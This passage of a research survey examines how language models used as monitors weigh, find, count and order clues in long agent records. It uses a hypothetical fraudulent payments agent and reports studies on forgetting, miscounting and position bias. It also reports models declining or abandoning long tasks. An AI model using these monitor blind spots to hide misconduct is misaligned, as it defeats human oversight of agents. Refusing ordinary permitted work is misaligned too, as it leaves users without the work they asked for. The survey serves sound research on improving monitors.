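The weight a model gives a clue can also change as later evidence comes in. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied this with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Under these rules, a red result is 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from another, so it should add 2.6 decibans in favor of the button that showed it, and a green result should subtract 7.

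The researchers fitted each player's choices with a model of leaky accumulation, in which a clue that arrived d rounds ago keeps a share e^(-bd) of its weight, where b is the rate of the leak. If b is 0, every clue keeps its full weight, as it should. If b is 0.1, a clue from ten rounds ago keeps 37% of its weight. The researchers describe players with b above 0 as forgetful. They also allow for stubborn players, who give each new clue less weight than the one before, so the earliest evidence dominates.

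The best players, human and machine, had values near zero, and many of the weaker models were strongly forgetful or stubborn. Longer reasoning usually moved a model closer to zero. In one game, the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b stayed with C when it reasoned briefly and switched to A when it reasoned at length. Across eight models, longer reasoning cut the wins lost through poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points.

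The biggest difference between the models, larger than leaks, was how closely their final choices followed the accumulated evidence. This explained 63% of the variation in those losses. Some models barely used the evidence they had accumulated.

Fifteen rounds are too few to show what happens over 500 steps, where even a slow loss of weight would matter. If a clue lost 1% of its remaining weight at each step, the approval limits that the payments agent checked at step 14 would keep less than 1% of their original weight by step 488. Nobody knows whether models discount earlier clues this way when the whole record is in their context.

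### Equal probabilities with different evidence behind them

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one coin has come up heads once in two tosses and another 20 times in 40. If an observer begins with no view about either coin, the estimated chance of heads on the next toss, after k heads in n tosses, is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 50% for both coins. One more head raises the estimate to 60% for the first coin but only 51% for the second.

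In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to test whether language models keep track of this difference. They gave a model 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarized as a count of heads and tails, and then added 16 new tosses. They calculated how many tosses the model treated the old evidence as worth from how far the new tosses moved its estimate. The result should be 64 in both cases. Across nine open-weight models, it was between 20 and 53 for the written-out tosses and between 9 and 151 for the summary, and the largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

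The researchers propose that these models work out each answer afresh from the text in front of them, without storing a count of the evidence. A result from three of the models supports this. When they reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 whether the tosses were summarized or written out. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out tosses.

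This matters for any monitor that works from a shortened history. Suppose the summary of the first 250 payments steps gives only an estimate that fraud is about 5% likely. That estimate could be based on one ambiguous invoice or on dozens of clues in both directions, and the changed bank details should move it much more in the first case. Including the number of clues in the summary may not help unless the model uses that number to calculate its new estimate.

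### Patterns where there are none

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models see connections that the evidence does not support. Two of its scenarios resemble a monitor's work. In one, a burst of emails comes before a promotion decision that a coworker may have influenced. In the other, business owners make visits before prices go up. The reader rates how strongly the events are connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means uncertain.

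People gave an average rating of 4.34, and nine language models gave an average of 5.37. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, gave 6.24. The models responded to better evidence. GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55 when the promotion and pricing decisions came before the emails and visits, and rose to 6.98 when records proved the connections. But its rating of 6.24 for the ambiguous version was already close to the top of the scale. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average to 11% above the human average.

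The experiment used only two scenarios, but in it most of the models treated suspicious timing as stronger evidence of a connection than people did. A rating above 4 is not necessarily a mistake, since suspicious timing is some evidence of a connection and nobody knows how much.

Another task has a clearer right answer. The reader sees 26 statements about one group, 18 of them favorable, and 13 about another, 9 of them favorable, and then picks a teammate from one group. Both groups have the same share of favorable statements, but GPT-5.2 picked from the smaller group only 12% of the time, compared with 46% for people. This preference is defensible because the coin formula gives the larger group a tiny advantage, 67.9% to 66.7%. In a follow-up, the researchers lowered the larger group's record to 16 favorable statements out of 24. The formula then gives the smaller group a slight advantage,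 but GPT-5.2 still picked the larger one 69% of the time. When both groups had the same number of statements, it usually picked the one with the better record.

Some models can use the rate of clues but easily switch to using the count, which would make a monitor rate long records as too suspicious.

### From coins and genes to suspicious conduct

In these experiments, unlike in monitoring, the designers knew the right answers, and most of the tests began from even or nearly even odds.

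At even odds, overreaction does limited damage, because clues point both ways and the errors partly cancel. In an agent's record, nearly every noticeable clue points toward guilt, while the evidence of innocence is spread over hundreds of quiet steps, each too weak to change a rounded probability. Suppose a monitor gives each of the ten payment oddities 6 decibans instead of 3 and ignores the quiet steps. Starting from one dishonest run in 1,000, it arrives at a 99.9% probability of fraud, whereas the right answer under the original assumptions was 0.7%.

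The operator could tell the monitor the base rate of fraud, but models do not reliably give such a number the right weight. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models were told what share of the texts was AI-written, then judged whether texts were AI-written. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models gave the stated share less weight than Bayes' theorem requires. Afterwards, five of six model families gave it too much weight, and the size of the effect depended on the wording. A monitor that gave the base rate too much weight would dismiss real evidence of fraud because fraud is rare.

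*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) distinguishes this error from ignoring how common the clue itself is. Suppose 90% of dishonest agents open an irrelevant file and 85% of honest ones do too, while 30% of dishonest agents split a payment below the signature limit and 1% of honest ones do. Opening the file then provides about a quarter of a deciban of evidence for dishonesty, and splitting the payment provides nearly 15. A reader who considers only the dishonest agents will wrongly think the file is the better clue.

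Models can do the arithmetic correctly but use made-up inputs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a model's reasoning about a theft trial in which a witness's testimony suggests that the accused had access to some marked shillings. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a guilty person having had access and 0.1 to an innocent one, which gives the testimony a weight of 9.5 decibans. Nothing in the calculation supports the 0.1. If half of all innocent suspects could have reached the coins, the weight would be 2.6 decibans.

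Some studies test directly how models judge misconduct, but they mostly measure overall verdicts rather than the weight given to each clue. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) gave seven AI systems twelve investment offers, some legitimate and some fraudulent, and found that they warned of fraud more consistently than ordinary people did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models as predictive monitors, comes closer to measuring weight because models rate how likely misconduct is. Most models, including GPT-5.4, gave overconfident ratings bunched at the extremes, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly. The benchmark also calculates what share of flags would be correct if 8% of cases were bad, a figure based on the rate of malicious user requests. Even at that rate, which is far above the one in 1,000 in the payments example, a monitor that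 catches 90% of bad cases and flags 10% of good ones is right in only 44% of its alarms.

Testers could use existing records to measure how much weight a monitor gives a single clue. Yang and colleagues' bank-transfer tests include pairs of records that are identical except for the planted transfers, so comparing the monitor's probabilities for the two versions would measure the weight directly. It is harder to establish whether that weight is right, because the right weight depends on how often dishonest agents split their payments, and the testers set that rate themselves in these records.

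## Finding and counting clues across a long record

A monitor can only weigh clues it has found. Recent models find the planted sentence in a plain needle test almost every time, and *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls that test largely saturated. A monitor probably won't find the ten oddities in the payments case as reliably, because a weak clue is much harder to find than a needle.

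### Matching words and recognizing clues

In most needle tests, the question shares words with the planted sentence, so a model asked to name Alice's favorite fish can look for text about Alice and fish. According to Xu and colleagues, models still rely heavily on such matches and retrieve facts much less well when the relevant ones are numerous and scattered. To train models without this shortcut, the researchers hid sentences such as "Alice loves the texture of salmon" in unrelated text, added similar sentences about people who like other foods, and asked who enjoys eating fish.

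A monitor has even less information about what to look for, because the instruction to find fraud shares no words with a payment made the day its invoice arrived. The monitor has to recognize the payment as odd, retain it for hundreds of steps and combine it with the other clues.

Finding two facts can be much harder than finding one. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question and cite every line that the answer depends on. In their easier test, two related facts sit in a long list of unrelated ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, or about 200,000 tokens.

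The harder test uses text from books. One planted sentence mentions that a character called Stuart is vegan, and the question is who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. A second planted sentence supplies the fact that connects the first to the question. Gemini 3 Flash cited each sentence more than 99% of the time. GPT-5 cited the first 95% of the time and the second 99%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first 65% of the time and the second 21%.

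Some of those omissions are harmless, because a model that already knows what brandade contains doesn't need the second sentence. In another version, the second sentence contradicted general knowledge, so the model had to take the fact from the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most questions correctly, but the Sonnet models did much worse. The weaker models had evidently been missing information they needed.

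Handing the search to a separate program does not solve this. Banerjee and colleagues also tested a standard search system, which ranks passages by similarity to the question, on questions that need two to four facts from a collection of news articles. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. In the book test, the system had to return about 217,000 characters of a million-character text to guarantee including both sentences. A monitor that relied on this kind of search would usually receive some of the evidence but rarely all of it.

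### Long lists of easy items

Oolong, the benchmark of labeled lists and game transcripts, tests how models perform when nearly every line matters. Bertsch and colleagues built the lists from ten existing collections of short texts, such as app reviews and news headlines, with two to ten possible labels each. They filtered out hard or mislabeled items, but this removed less than 0.7% of any collection, so the items were mostly easy to begin with. They drew a random mix of labels for each list so that a model couldn't guess the answer from how common each label usually is. The lists double in length from 1,000 tokens to 4 million, with 400 questions at each length.

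There are three types of question. Counting questions are about the whole list, such as how many reviews are positive. User questions are about the items from certain users, so the model also has to match user numbers. Timeline questions are about how the labels changed over time. These are harder because the model has to work out whether each date is before or after another.

An answer that is a label, a date or a user must match exactly. A numerical answer gets partial credit of 0.75 raised to the power of the error. If the right count is 40, an answer of 38 scores 0.75², or 0.56, and an answer of 30 scores 0.06.

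This rule penalizes the same relative error more heavily on long lists. An 8,000-token list of app reviews has about 155 items, so an error of 1% of the list is only one or two items and still earns more than half the credit. A 128,000-token list has about 2,500 items, so a 1% error is about 25 items and earns almost nothing, though it would hardly matter for a monitor. Part of the decline in the scores below therefore comes from the scoring rule.

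| Model | Lists, 8,000 tokens | Lists, 32,000 | Lists, 128,000 | Games, 55,000 | Games, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 47.8 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
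| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

On the 128,000-token lists, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model in the study to score above 50%.

Models could lose points by labeling items wrongly or by failing to gather and combine the labels. To separate these causes, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to every item and tested four models again. Scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points, so most of the shortfall remained. The correct labels did not consistently help more on longer lists, as they should have if labeling mistakes had been accumulating. They also helped the small GPT-5-nano no more than GPT-5. Results were similar on the game transcripts. Given background such as the level of each spell, GPT-5 gained 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.6.

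So even a monitor that could immediately classify a step as odd or normal might still miscount the odd ones.

### Runs that end without an answer

A model can make the task easier by writing a label for each item as it reasons and then adding up the labels. This works only if it has room for all the labels. At 20 tokens per item, a list of 2,500 reviews takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that this is why high reasoning effort helped GPT-5-nano on short lists but made little difference on lists longer than 64,000 tokens. On lists of 256,000 tokens, high effort did slightly worse than low effort.

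Some models kept labeling until they ran out of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of a sample of its runs, and 27% of the sample included debate about whether the task was possible. With 256,000-token lists, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before answering on 64% of the questions, although the lists filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro did the same on 45% of the questions at that length but only 12% at 512,000 tokens, and the researchers could not explain why.

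GPT-5.2 often refused the task instead. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, or about 17% overall. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, or 37% overall. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, but scored lower overall mainly because it attempted fewer.

Agents that search the web for answers can also give up early. *Context rot* is the decline in a model's performance as its context fills up. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four leading open-weight models on three sets of search tasks. As the context grew, the agents more often gave up or gave an uncertain answer too soon. Experiments that pruned the context linked this behavior to the accumulated text. Managing the context and filtering out runs that showed signs of rot both helped.

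Coding agents also often do better with less text. When Belcak and colleagues limited agents to short, compacted contexts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat its normal score at every limit tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse only at the tightest limit, 16,000 tokens, where it lost 1.2 points. At other limits it gained as much as 4.8 points. A monitor may gain less, because compaction can remove a weak clue before its importance is clear.

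An operator must also decide what to do when a monitor returns no verdict. Flagging every such run would send many honest long runs to human reviewers, but clearing them all would leave some of the longest records effectively unmonitored.

### Newer models

The models in the table are about a year old or older. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Oolong's lists at 128,000 tokens. It scored 64% when it read the list directly, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. When it worked as an agent with tools, it scored 70% to 86%. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did quite well on its simpler tasks at a similar length, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

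The latest models still leave things out when they work with long records. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on long, fragmented medical files. The company Wisedocs created the test, and its *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* gives the example of a claims professional who has to reconstruct what happened to a patient over 150 visits. The best accuracy score is 98.9%, by GPT-6.2 Sol, but the best completeness score is only 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. A response passes if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record, and the highest pass rate is 43.9%, by Claude Fable 5.2. These models rarely misstate what is in the file but often omit something that matters, which is the bigger worry for a monitor that has to add up scattered clues.

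Training on long texts helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues trained three open-weight models on about 14,000 examples that required finding, combining and reasoning over scattered facts, which raised the models' average scores on seven long-context benchmarks by 3.2 to 7.2 points. In *TrajLong* (2026), extra training that included long agent records raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on Oolong's lists from 52% to 58.5%. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 41% to 54%, but training without the long-context stage produced nearly all of that gain.

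### Innocent text that resembles the clue

A needle test usually hides its needle in text about something else. In the payments record, the new supplier's invoice is harder to find because it is among hundreds of similar invoices, nearly all harmless.

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how misleading passages in a long context affect models' answers. They gave models a question, one passage containing the answer, and enough other passages to fill a context of up to 128,000 tokens. Some of the other passages were irrelevant, either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky. The rest were misleading because they covered the same topic as the question but didn't contain the answer. They kept the total length fixed and varied the share of the other passages that were misleading from zero to 100%.

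Accuracy fell steeply as the misleading share rose from zero to 10%, then more slowly as it rose further. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the first 10% accounted for 58% of the total loss on one set of questions, compared with the 10% expected from a steady decline. The same pattern appeared in most combinations of model, question set and length.

The researchers explain the curve by how models distribute attention among passages. Suppose each passage's share of attention is its pull divided by the total pull of all passages. The right passage has a pull of 100, each irrelevant passage has a pull of 1, and each misleading passage has a pull of 50. Next to 100 irrelevant passages, the right one gets 100/200, or 50%, of the attention. If misleading passages replace ten of the irrelevant ones, the total rises to 690 and the right passage's share falls to 14%. If they replace all 100,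 its share is 2%. The first ten misleading passages cause about three quarters of the loss because they already take up most of the attention.

Filtering out only some of the misleading passages may therefore do little to help a monitor. When Gao and colleagues did this, accuracy improved mainly because the text got shorter. Accuracy recovered substantially only when they removed nearly all of the misleading passages. A filter that cut half the ordinary invoices from the payments record would still leave hundreds of steps that look like the ones the monitor needs. The models in the main results were open-weight and fairly small, though, and each question had one clear answer, so the effect could be weaker for the best current models.

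### How attention loses count

Almost all the language models in these tests are based on the transformer, a neural network in which each token collects information from other tokens in a step called attention. The network gives every visible token a score and uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average what the tokens contain.

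Attention weights must add up to 1, so each token's share tends to shrink as the text grows. Suppose one useful token gets 1,000 times as much weight as any other. It receives 9% of the attention among 10,000 tokens, but only 0.2% among 500,000. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this dilution and notes that some attention also goes to "sinks", tokens that absorb weight without being useful. The loss can be large even in short texts. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model tested on a 4,096-token sample of agent work gave 13.5% of its attention to the content after standard training, compared with 41.4% after training designed to counter dilution.

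A model can overcome dilution when it is looking for one distinctive item. Since softmax uses the exponential of each score, the useful token's score only has to rise with the logarithm of the length. In the example, an increase of about 4 would restore its 9% share at 500,000 tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed retrieval at around a million tokens to dilution, and tries a correction of this kind that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents. Another option is to give most tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that such attention can stay concentrated at any length, provided that few tokens keep a nonzero weight.

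Sharper attention does not solve the other problem, which is that an average does not preserve a count. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that a transformer with no information about token order represents "10" and "1100" identically, because half the digits in each are ones. An average over the payments record would likewise be the same for two odd steps in 100 as for ten in 500. But at the rates assumed earlier, 2% for a dishonest agent and 1% for an honest one, the shorter record supplies 1.7 decibans of evidence for dishonesty and the longer one 8.5.

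Real transformers do have information about order, and many texts begin or end with a special marker that can serve as a reference point. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a single attention layer can count with such a marker. If the marker has g times the weight of one counted token, n counted tokens together receive a share n/(n + g) of the attention. With g at 100, going from one token to two raises the share by 0.0097, but going from 100 to 101 raises it by only 0.0025. Because the shares get closer together as the count grows, a rule that estimates the count in proportion to the share cannot be exact for every count.

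The researchers prove that such a layer's output can still round to the correct count, but only if its parameters grow with the maximum length. How fast they must grow depends on where the network rescales its signals. If the layer instead has a separate output for every possible count, its parameters can stay small, but the number of outputs must grow with the maximum length. Attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can count exactly at any length with fixed parameters. Early evidence for this came from *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), where a small standard transformer counted colored grid cells correctly only 25% to 32% of the time, while a version without softmax or rescaling was always right.

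*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on counting that depend on how many kinds of token there are. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. If the list has at least as many positions as there are kinds of token, each kind can have its own position, and the network can keep a separate count of each. If there are more kinds than positions, their representations overlap, and this method makes errors that grow at least as fast as the square root of the text's length.

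The network can instead attend only to tokens that match the one it is counting, which gives each match a weight of 1 divided by the count. It then has to recover the count from that weight. Counts of 10 and 11 give weights of 0.100 and 0.091, which are easy to tell apart, but the weights for 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about a millionth. The part of the network that converts the weight into a count must therefore get wider in proportion to the length of the text. By contrast, a transformer of fixed size can in theory find a needle in a text of any length. This difference is the clearest theoretical reason why a high needle score does not imply an ability to count.

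Language models may still be able to count despite these theorems, because many of the strictest limits apply to a single layer and real models have dozens. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can recognize a wide class of patterns defined by polynomial relations between counts. The theorems also assume that the items to count are identical tokens. A monitor's task is harder in this respect, because a missing website and a split payment share no token, and the network has to recognize both as unusual before it can count them.

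Sometimes the network has the count but doesn't use it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) recovered the count from the internal signals of six open-weight models at every depth it tested. But on sequences with several kinds of item, the models did not use that count in their answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces mistakes in counting repeated tokens to the same kind of failure.

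Written reasoning gets around this by putting the count into the text. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) found that models that reason go back to the items, write out running totals, and use those totals in the final answer. A running total such as "7 odd steps so far" is a single distinctive item, which models are good at finding. This may be why reasoning helps on Oolong until the list is too long to write out.

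### Labeling each item separately

An obvious objection to Oolong is that a program could have the items in its lists labeled one at a time and then tally the results. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a program could also solve needle tests by asking whether each sentence is the needle, and that ordinary users upload whole files without dividing them. That is a fair defense of the benchmark, but a company that runs a monitor is not an ordinary user and can write the program.

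Dividing the work helps. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares results for GPT-5 on 199 of Oolong's list questions, with texts of up to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59% when it read the whole text at once, 64% in a system that passes pieces of the text to further model calls, and 72% as a coding agent. The scores may fall short of 100% because dividing the work also creates errors. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that mistakes in labeling the pieces and in merging the results compound as the text gets longer.

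Labeling items separately is reliable when a model can judge each item correctly without seeing the others and when each event appears only once. Oolong's lists meet both conditions, but its game transcripts do not. Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower on the transcripts with a search tool and the ability to run code than when it read them directly.

In one task from Pham and colleagues' benchmark, a model reads 700 memos containing 2,500 statements and has to find the 15 memos that contradict the rest. A program that examined each memo separately would find none of them, because finding a contradiction requires combining memos. For example, one memo might say that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, and another that she teaches on Monday at 9 a.m. A third memo that puts the Algebra 101 teacher in a class on Friday at 2 p.m. is wrong, but a reader can only know that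 by combining the first two.

GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly the right 15 memos in 44% of cases when it read them directly. That is better than it sounds, because one miss or false alarm makes the whole answer wrong. A model that caught each memo 95% of the time, with no false alarms, would get all 15 only 46% of the time, though catching 95% of weak clues is usually enough for a monitor.

Mini-swe-agent, a simple system that lets the model run commands and write scripts, raised the score to 100% at half the cost of direct reading. An efficient way to do this task is to read the memos once, put their statements into a table and have a program check every combination. Tools alone do not guarantee an improvement, since another coding system, OpenCode, lowered the score to 10%.

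On a different task, using mini-swe-agent lowered the same model's score from 58% to 42%. The model had to find the five people out of 160 who met several conditions, using evidence in varied wording. For example, a fondness for watermelon counts as enjoying fruit, but owning a watermelon-scented candle does not. The score may have fallen because scripts are less useful when the evidence needs interpretation.

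The payments record contains both kinds of clue. A program could put every invoice date, payment date and amount into a table and easily find the same-day payment and the two halves of the split bill. It could not determine whether "by phone" is a normal way to record an approval at this company. It would also compare only the columns someone had thought to include, and few people would think to add one for whether a supplier has a website.

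## How a clue's position changes its effect

The payments agent opened the list of approval limits at step 14 and filed an incomplete report at step 488. If the order of these clues is irrelevant to whether the agent is guilty, a monitor should reach the same verdict whichever clue it reads first.

### The order-invariance standard

Bayes' theorem always meets this standard. The weights of independent clues are added together, so their order doesn't affect the total. When clues are related, the weight of each can depend on which clues came before it, but the total is still the same in any order. For example, if the record mentions the missing website twice, whichever mention the monitor reads first gets the full weight and the other gets none.

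*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this property path independence and notes that people often violate it. Classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn found both primacy (too much weight on early evidence) and recency (too much weight on late evidence). Language models violate it too. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a model the same data points in different orders and asked it to predict an unknown function. The model's final predictions depended on the order, while those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, did not.

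Testers often settle for the weaker standard that average accuracy should be the same in every order. Suppose that moving the clues from the start of the record to the end makes a monitor catch 50 guilty runs it had missed and miss 50 it had caught. Its average accuracy stays the same, even though the move changed 100 verdicts.

A clue's position can affect a verdict in two ways. The monitor may fail to retrieve the clue, so the missing website never enters its reasoning, or it may retrieve the clue and give it the wrong weight. Asking the monitor to list the relevant clues helps distinguish these failures. If it lists the missing website, but that clue barely changes the probability when it comes late, the problem is the weight. Most position experiments measure retrieval because they put the answer in a single document. The test by Igoe and colleagues measured weight, using one compelling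 result among ten short items.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known position effect, called "lost in the middle", is a failure of retrieval. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which was relevant, and varied that document's position. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, with GPT-3.5 and Claude doing much worse when the relevant document was in the middle.

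Newer models show little position bias on tests where one document among many is relevant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used 20 documents and put the relevant one in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Some of a two-point gap may be chance, because five scores will nearly always differ a little even if position has no effect. Training data can also reduce the bias in small models. In *LongCrafter* (2026), two small models trained on questions about scattered evidence found the right document almost every time, wherever it was among 20. With other training data, accuracy fell as the document moved later, to as low as 40%.

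Position still matters on harder tasks. *MGAL* (2026), a long-context benchmark that tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, found that accuracy on its word- and paragraph-level tasks was lowest when the answer was in the middle. But when models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best when the gap was in the middle, apparently because they relied on overlapping words and simple connectors.

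Choosing from a long list is closer to a monitor's job. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) had models select promising materials from a pool of candidates. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the whole pool of steels at once, it chose almost nothing after the first 100 entries. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list. The bias toward early entries was much weaker when the models saw the candidates in small batches. A monitor with the same bias as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked to pick the most suspicious of 500 steps, would probably miss the payment that the agent split at step 240.

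### Why the ends of a text have an advantage

One explanation starts with causal masking, which in most language models lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Early tokens can therefore influence every later token, and this advantage grows with each layer.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and in every layer each token becomes the average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token contains equal shares of all three. In the second layer, it averages these new tokens. The original first token makes up all of the new first token, half of the new second token, and a third of the new third token, so its share of the last token is now (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 61%.

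Real networks also have residual connections, which carry a token's existing content past each layer and combine it with the layer's output. These give the last token a direct path to the answer. If each token keeps half its old content in every layer and takes the other half from the average, a U-shape appears even with three tokens:

| Share of the last token's content | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
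|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, averaging only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, averaging only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Chowdhury derives the general formula for a long text. With H layers of averaging and no residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, is

influence = (ln(1/x))^(H - 1) / (H - 1)!

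With two layers, step 14 of the payments record would have about 147 times as much influence as step 488. Residual connections add a spike of influence at the very end.

Chowdhury found the U-shape in an untrained 24-layer network with random parameters. It remained after training, when the ratio of highest to lowest influence was roughly 1,000:1, up from 100:1. Influence here means how strongly a small change to a token affects the final state, not whether the model can retrieve a fact. Chowdhury acknowledges this and does not consider the bias insurmountable.

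*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar theory on trained models. An earlier theory, which left out residual connections, predicted that all influence would end up on the first token in a deep enough network. The 2026 paper estimated how much of its input each layer keeps and how much it mixes across tokens, which reduced the average error in predicted influence by about 85% across 30 combinations of model and dataset. It also showed that a position encoding, which tells the network where tokens are, increases the influence of recent tokens if it favors nearby ones.

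The way models look up facts may also favor the beginning. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave small models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." A question about Bob shifted the model's internal state toward "the second fact", regardless of the names used. Zhou measured this shift and added it to the model's state while the model read a new list of four facts. One model then answered with the intended fact 84% of the time, and two others did so 54% and 36% of the time. The models' internal representations of later positions were close together, which made the first fact the easiest to retrieve.

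### Clues that come before their context

Causal masking also means that a model processes a clue without access to later text. Suppose the payments agent pays the new supplier on the day its invoice arrives, and only later steps show that other suppliers wait thirty days. The monitor's representations at the tokens for the same-day payment cannot include that information, so it has to connect the two facts at later tokens.

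In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how order affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Across 21 small models, accuracy was 14.7 points lower when the passage came after the question and options than when it came before. The models could still repeat the options accurately. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell by 26.8 points. Models in which every token can attend to the whole text had almost no gap between the two orders.

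Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, because the model could then process the options with the passage already in context. Step-by-step reasoning cut the gap to 7.5 points. Repeating earlier clues to a monitor after it has processed information about what is normal for the company might similarly help.

### Training models to recall lists

Training can also create position effects. If the most recent information is usually the most useful for predicting the next word, a model will learn to favor it. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested this idea by training two GPT-2 models and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns.

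In one task, the models had to recall the whole list in any order. They did so almost perfectly but tended to start from the beginning, although the task rewarded every position equally. In another task, they had to recall only the end of the list, anywhere from the last noun to the last seven. The final noun was therefore always required and the seventh from the end only sometimes, and the models recalled later nouns better. After training on both tasks, the GPT-2 models recalled nouns at the beginning and end of the list better than those in the middle. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it began its answers from either end of the list.

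The researchers then trained other architectures to recall whole lists. A recurrent network, which reads from left to right and keeps a running memory, showed strong primacy, but T5, whose encoder sees the whole list at once, did not. In the GPT-2 and Llama models, when the researchers disrupted layers that concentrated attention on the first token, primacy disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, but recall of the last few nouns did not change significantly.

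These experiments show that training demands can produce the U-shape, but not how much of it in large models comes from ordinary training text. Reading from left to right doesn't always produce primacy. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) compared a Transformer with two state-space models, which also carry forward a running memory, varying the position of one relevant document among nine others. The Transformer was 5.2 points more accurate when the document came first than when it was in the middle, while the state-space models were 0.1 and 1.8 points less accurate. All three were 7.5 to 10.5 points more accurate when it was at the end than in the middle.

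The layout of the prompt mattered as much as the architecture. Switching to another template reduced the Transformer's primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5, and asking the question both before and after the documents gave a state-space model 10.3 points of primacy when it previously had none. These were small, older models, but their primacy is very unlikely to be a fixed property of the architecture, because it changed so much with the template.

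### Are order effects inevitable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that position effects are mathematically unavoidable in models that process text sequentially. Their theorems assume that no token attends to later ones, that at least one token attends to an earlier one, and that the output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

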